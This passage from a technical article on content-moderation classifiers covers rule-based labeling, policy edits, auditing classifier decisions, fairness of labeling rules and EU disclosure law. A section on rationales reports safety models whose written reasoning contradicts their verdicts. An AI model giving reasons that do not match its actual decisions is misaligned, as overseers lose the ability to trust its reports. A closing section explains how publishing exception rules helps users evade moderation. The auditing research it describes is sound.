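These scores make the models look worse than they would in ordinary moderation, where one violated rule is usually enough to remove a post. If errors were independent, a model that judged each rule correctly 96.3% of the time would get the whole list right in 54% of cases with 16 rules and 34% with 29. GPT-5.5's drop on the second set could come entirely from the longer policies. Its drop on the third set is too large to come from length alone, because the hypothetical model would score about 29% there.

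GPT-OSS-Safeguard, an open model that OpenAI built to apply custom policies, did have serious trouble with exceptions. It scored 2% on the second set, far below the roughly 18% that the same calculation predicts. Judging one rule at a time mostly solved the problem, but in that test the researchers had already organized the relevant policy context for each rule. A team that has recorded which clauses are exceptions to which others could do the same. One common error, which a keyword rule for satire would also make, was applying an exception because one phrase matched, even though the rest of the conversation showed that the exception didn't apply.

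A model can misapply even a simple numerical edit to its policy. In *Jev-Guard*, Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026) changed the rules given to a small model that reviews AI agents' actions. After one edit cut the data retention limit from 90 days to 30, one of the model's two outputs still called all six newly prohibited actions compliant. The other caught all six but also flagged six permitted 14-day cases. A program that compares the retention period with the limit would get all of these right. The researchers recommend testing every edit on both cases whose labels should change and cases whose labels should stay the same.

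### Choosing between them

Updating labels with rules is more reliable when the change depends on something a program can check, such as a label, number, date or list of names. Editing the policy text is usually faster when the change depends on meaning, or when the policy prohibits something that no existing rule detects. Willner says his company, which sells a service built on CoPE, took about an hour to produce a labeler for requests to undress real people in images. The labeler handles euphemisms and several languages, which rules would need many word patterns to match, though he had tested it on only one dataset.

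Many policy changes depend on what a post means. In the CaseLaw experiment, industry experts wrote four exemptions for posts about conflict between men and women, which changed the correct label of 10,000 of 50,000 posts. One exempts constructive viewpoints and another exempts sadness or regret that isn't hostile, both of which programs would struggle to detect.

CaseLaw labels each new post by a vote among up to 16 similar posts in a library, rather than by rules or a policy prompt, so updating it for a new policy means correcting the library's labels. After the update, its average recall across four risk levels fell only from 84% to 83%. A general-purpose model with the policy in its prompt fell from 50% to 46%, and a fine-tuned model, apparently not retrained on the revised labels, fell from 77% to 66%. But the library had 40,000 posts, so if the changes were evenly spread, expert moderators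 would have had to relabel about 8,000 of them.

Editing the policy text mainly saves the time needed to retrain and deploy a classifier. A careful team still has to revise its gold labels and test the new wording. The time saved matters in an emergency, when a team can run a policy-conditioned classifier on the affected posts the same day and retrain its faster classifier later.

The team can also use each method to check the other. Running the old and new rules on the archive identifies posts whose label should change and many more whose label should not. After people check a sample of both groups, the team can run a policy-conditioned classifier on those posts, first with the old policy text and then with the new. If the classifier still flags labeled satire under the new text, it isn't following the edit.

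Song and colleagues' method of building their training data suggests a better way to organize the rules. Three models described each image with simple facts, such as whether it showed a weapon or a medical setting, and a majority vote settled disagreements. Short programs then computed the verdict under each policy from those facts. A text platform could likewise keep its rules' votes on the facts separate from the policy's logic. Adding the satire exception would then change only that logic. The platform wouldn't need to re-estimate the accuracy of the rules that detect insults, because the exception wouldn't change whether a post contains one.

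## What an auditor can and cannot trace

Suppose the classifier removes the post "He called me a pathetic idiot in front of everyone", and its author appeals. The post reports abuse, so H3 allows it. To find out what went wrong, an auditor can start from the classifier's score and work back toward the policy.

| Link | Kind | What the auditor can do |
|---|---|---|
| Post to score | Exact | Run the stored classifier again |
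| Score to training posts | Statistical | Estimate which training posts mattered most |
| Training post to probabilistic label | Exact | Look up the label |
| Probabilistic label to votes | Exact arithmetic on estimated weights | Recalculate the label |
| Vote to rule version | Exact | Run that version of the code again |
| Rule version to clause | A developer's claim | Read both and judge whether the program fits the clause |

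An auditor can easily check most of this chain. For example, they can recompute the label of 0.14 for the training post about Senator Ruiz from the votes of `insult_words` and `official_work` and the estimated accuracies of those two functions, although the estimates may be wrong.

An auditor can trace any training label to the policy clauses behind it, but can't trace the classifier's decision on a new post to specific clauses. Every training post changes the classifier's weights, and the finished weights don't show which post caused which change.

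Running the rules on the disputed post doesn't identify a policy clause, because every rule abstains. The post has neither the nearby "you" or username that `insult_words` requires nor the quotation marks that `quotes_abuse` requires. Even when a rule does vote, its clause is a possible reason for the removal and may not have caused the classifier's decision. Abstentions are also common, and a team trains a classifier largely to cover posts with no votes, for which the rules can't supply a clause.

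### What to store

| Record | What it lets an auditor check |
|---|---|
| Each rule's code, version and date | Whether the rule really casts the recorded vote |
| Copies of word lists, databases and LLM answers | Whether a vote changed because the data behind a rule changed |
| Clause numbers and the policy version | Which clauses have no rule, and which rules an amendment affects |
| Label matrix | Coverage and conflicts, overall or for one group of users |
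| Label-model weights and base rate | Whether each probabilistic label follows from its votes |
| Gold-set results, by clause and group | How often the rules and the classifier are right |
| Classifier, training list and removal threshold | Whether the score and the decision are reproducible |

Teams can easily forget the second row. If Ruiz has left the Senate and someone has updated the list of office-holders, rerunning the old `official_work` code gives a different vote from the one in the label matrix. Of these records, only the gold-set results give evidence of accuracy, since a label can be perfectly reproducible and still wrong.

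A team that labels with an LLM can store the prompt, the policy text, the model version and settings, the answer and a written rationale. If it runs an open model itself, it can also repeat the call. Whether the labels come from an LLM or from rules, an auditor can't trace the trained classifier's decisions back to them. The advantage of rules is that an auditor can recompute each label from the stored votes and weights, which a written rationale doesn't allow.

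### Why a rationale may not be the cause

If an LLM writes its verdict before its rationale, the rationale can't have influenced the verdict. Even when the rationale comes first, the verdict may not follow from it. *ConsisGuard* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes safety models that recognize a harmful intent in their reasoning and then output "safe", and others that output "unsafe" after reasoning that supports allowing the text.

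To fix this, they train the model on examples in which the rationale applies the policy correctly and leads to the decision. They also adjust the model so that the internal components behind its reasoning and its verdict stay linked. Both kinds of mismatch became rarer, and the 7-billion-parameter version averaged an F1 of 81.6 on harmful prompts, compared with 69.9 for the model they started from.

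Wang and colleagues overstate the value of the resulting rationale when they call it an audit trail. The LLM that wrote the training rationales was given the correct decision first, so it was justifying a known answer. Checking that the rationale matches the verdict can catch careless errors, but a match doesn't show that the verdict would have changed without the stated reason.

An auditor can test that directly by deleting the cited clause and running the model again. DynaGuard usually failed the similar test described earlier. The rule citations that Badhe and Tiwari collect in LEDGER need the same test, because the model generates them too.

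### Estimating which rule was responsible

An auditor can use statistics to partly trace a classifier's prediction back to the rules that labeled its training data. *Understanding Programmatic Weak Supervision via Source-aware Influence Function* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives a method for estimating how much each rule's vote on each training post contributed to a particular prediction.

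Under majority vote, a post with two "violating" votes and one "allowed" vote gets a label of ⅔. If *q* is the classifier's probability of a violation, the training loss for that post splits into one piece per vote:

loss = −⅓ ln q − ⅓ ln q − ⅓ ln(1 − q)

The method then asks what would happen to the disputed post if one piece had slightly more weight in training. Retraining the classifier for every piece would take far too long, so it uses an approximation:

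influence = −g(post)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(piece)

Here g(piece) is the gradient of the piece's loss, which describes how the piece pushes on the classifier's weights. H describes how firmly the training data as a whole hold those weights in place, and g(post) converts the resulting shift into a change in the loss on the disputed post. The auditor has to supply the correct label for that post, here "allowed". A positive score means the piece pushed the classifier toward the mistake. The scores of all the pieces in `insult_words` add up to the rule's total influence.

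The researchers tested how well the method finds wrong votes on 13 datasets, given a labeled validation set. The scores below are average precision, where 1 is perfect. The simple check compares each vote with the labels of similar validation items. The last column gives the best of four versions of the method.

| Label model | Simple check | Source-aware influence |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0.64 | 0.88 |
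| Snorkel | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Dawid and Skene | 0.64 | 0.70 |

The gains were largest on images. For spam in YouTube comments, the task closest to moderation, flagging votes that disagreed with the majority scored 0.95, while the best influence method scored 0.92. Influence scores were still useful for choosing what to remove before retraining. Removing the most harmful pieces lowered the average test loss under majority vote from 0.78 to 0.51, while removing whole training items lowered it to 0.66.

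The rule identified as the source of a mistake can change with the label model. In one example, three classifiers, each trained with a different label model, mistook the same picture of a dog for a golf club. The rules in this task were image classifiers trained on different styles of picture. With majority vote, the method traced the mistake to the rule trained on quick sketches; with Dawid and Skene's model, to the one trained on paintings; and with Snorkel, to the one trained on clip art. All three answers may be right, since the classifiers were different, but an auditor can't assume that an explanation for one version of the pipeline holds for the next.

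The method has other limits. The split into pieces is exact only when votes add up, as in majority vote, so Zhang and colleagues used an additive approximation for the other two label models. Their main experiments used logistic regression, a much simpler classifier than most platforms would deploy. They note that influence scores are better for ranking causes than for measuring them. An auditor could reasonably use the ranking to decide which rules to read first, but shouldn't tell a user that `insult_words` was 70% responsible.

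Exact attribution is possible with a nearest-neighbor classifier. *WeShap* (Guan and Koudas, 2024) combines votes by majority and classifies each new item by averaging the labels of its nearest neighbors in the training data. Suppose the disputed post has four neighbors. Three have a single "violating" vote from `insult_words`, and the fourth has one vote each way. The score is (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.5) / 4 = 0.875, and the auditor can list every vote behind it, with its clause. This record does not explain why those four posts count as similar to the disputed one, which depends on a language model's representation of the text. Xiaohongshu's CaseLaw also classifies posts by comparing them with similar ones, so it could offer the same kind of record.

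In this setting, Guan and Koudas can calculate each rule's Shapley value, its average contribution to accuracy over every order in which the rules could be added. These values also helped choose rules for other classifiers. With Snorkel's label model and logistic regression, the rules with the highest Shapley values gave an average accuracy of 76.8%, compared with 73.2% for rules ranked by source-aware influence and 72.1% for a random order. Guan and Koudas also construct a case in which a rule that is right only half the time is essential, because it votes on items near the boundary between the classes. An auditor who deletes rules based on accuracy alone could therefore make the classifier worse.

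### Errors that fall on some groups

An auditor who traces one decision won't see that the same mistake keeps happening to the same people. Badhe and Tiwari summarize research in which classifiers mistook African American English and reclaimed slurs for hate speech, and produced more false positives when text contained words such as "gay", "Muslim" and "Jewish".

The source of such errors can be easy to see in word rules. One of the seven word lists that *Mitigating Source Bias for Fairer Weak Supervision* used to detect toxic comments contains "black", "white", "african" and "chinese". By itself, this list flagged comments that mention Black people 63 percentage points more often than other comments. None of the other six lists had a gap above 6 points. Anyone reading the rules could have spotted the problem before running them, which is an advantage over an LLM with the same bias.

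A rule's errors on dialect are harder to spot in its code, and the label model won't reveal them. Suppose a community uses a reclaimed slur in 400 of 1,000 posts, and none of the 1,000 violates the policy. Three rules that match the slur all vote "violating" on those 400 posts and "allowed" on the rest. Because the rules agree on every post, the triplet method estimates that each is 100% accurate, when each is actually 60% accurate.

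The same study proposes a correction that estimates each rule's accuracy separately for each group. Where the estimates differ enough, it replaces the rule's votes in the less accurate group with its votes on similar items from the other group. On HateXplain, the best version cut the gap in flagging rates from 17 points to 7 and raised F1 from 0.59 to 0.69. But the accuracy estimates come from the triplet method, so in the reclaimed slur example the correction would treat the rule as more accurate for the community it misjudges, and could copy its votes on that community's items to similar items from everyone else.

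On CivilComments, the correction nearly eliminated the gap but sharply reduced F1. The researchers attribute the drop to the rarity of toxic comments. Annotators had marked 32% of the comments mentioning Black people as toxic, compared with 11% of the others, so equal flagging rates would be the wrong target unless the annotators were biased, which is possible.

The correction also damages the audit trail. After it runs, the vote stored for one post may be the rule's vote on a different post, so rerunning the rules no longer reproduces the label matrix. A team that uses this method should keep the original votes and record which post each replacement came from.

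Changing how labels are combined doesn't remove the need for gold labels. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) reports that unfair annotators affected majority vote, Dawid and Skene's method and a neural network that learns from the annotators' labels directly. Some newer methods look for biased labels without a clean reference set. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (Parikh, Frank and colleagues, 2026) compares training labels with a model's confident predictions, but reducing the disparity still requires knowing which group has the cleaner labels. *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* (2026) traces wrong predictions on handwritten digits and chest X-rays back to suspect training labels, but identifying the wrong predictions requires correctly labeled test items.

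The gold set also has to contain enough posts from each group. If a community writes 2% of posts, a random gold set of 2,000 includes about 40 posts from that community. A false-positive rate of 20% measured on 40 allowed posts has a margin of error of about 12 points. Reducing that to 5 points takes about 250 allowed posts from the community. The annotators also need to understand its dialect, because the audit won't detect the rules' errors on slang if the annotators make the same errors. *Quantifying and mitigating the impact of label errors on model disparity metrics* (2023) examines how errors in test labels undermine a fairness audit.

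Adding more of the community's posts to the training data is also a risky fix. In experiments on census and medical data, *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) found that leaving a disadvantaged group out of training gave fairer results than including it when the group's labels were even weakly biased. This isn't a reason to exclude people, but it suggests repairing the labeling rules before collecting more posts.

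### What the law asks for

Article 17 of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) requires a hosting service that removes or demotes content to send the affected user a clear and specific statement of reasons. The statement must give the facts behind the decision, disclose any use of automated tools, identify the law or contract term at issue, explain why the content breaches it, and tell the user how to seek redress. The explanation must be precise enough for the user to pursue redress effectively.

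Other articles deal with automation more generally. Article 14 requires a service's terms to describe its moderation tools, including algorithmic decision-making. Article 15 requires transparency reports to include indicators of the automated tools' accuracy and possible error rate. Under Article 20, an online platform can't decide a user's complaint by automated means alone, and qualified staff must supervise the decision.

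A clause-linked training label would not meet Article 17 by itself, because it explains the label of some other post, and the platform needs a clause for the post it removed. The platform could train a separate classifier for each clause, so that the output at least names the suspected violation, or run the rules on the removed post and cite any that vote. For the post about the pathetic idiot, the first method might produce "H1: insults aimed at a private person", which looks complete but is wrong. A clause number alone also doesn't explain why the clause applies, whereas "You called @dana an idiot, and H1 prohibits insults aimed at private people" gives the user a fact to dispute.

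However, Article 17 requires an explanation of why the content breaches the terms, and doesn't expressly require an account of the classifier's internal calculation. A reviewer who reads the post and writes an accurate justification may therefore satisfy it, even if the classifier flagged the post for some other reason. This makes the difference between the stated reason and the actual cause of the flag more a technical problem than a legal one, provided the justification is correct and the platform discloses its use of automation.

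Clause-linked records are probably more useful for the other duties. Gold-set results provide the error rates for transparency reports, and a reviewer handling a complaint can see which clause to check first. LLM labels can support both duties too, if the team tests them against gold labels and asks the model for the clause along with the verdict.

### The cost of disclosure

Detailed reasons also help people evade the rules. If a platform tells a spammer which web address triggered a removal, the spammer can register another one. The European Union makes some allowance for this in Article 17, which exempts deceptive, high-volume commercial content from the statement of reasons. The exemption wouldn't cover someone who is harassing an ex-partner and wants to know which words to avoid.

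Rules for exceptions are the most dangerous to publish. Someone who learns how `official_work` operates can keep an insult and add a senator's name and the word "budget", whereas someone who learns the list in `insult_words` must still drop or disguise those words. The production classifier may not follow the rules exactly, which offers some protection, but that protection is weaker when the classifier matches the rules as closely as BERT did in the Reddit experiment.

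Secrecy also has limits, because users can discover a pattern by posting variations and seeing what stays up. A sensible compromise is to publish the clauses and measured error rates, tell each affected user which clause and passage are at issue, and show the code, word lists and votes only to auditors bound by confidentiality. Showing users the passage still reveals something about the rule, but the platform can reduce the damage by relying partly on signals that are hard to fake, as Facebook does when it judges accounts by their connections.
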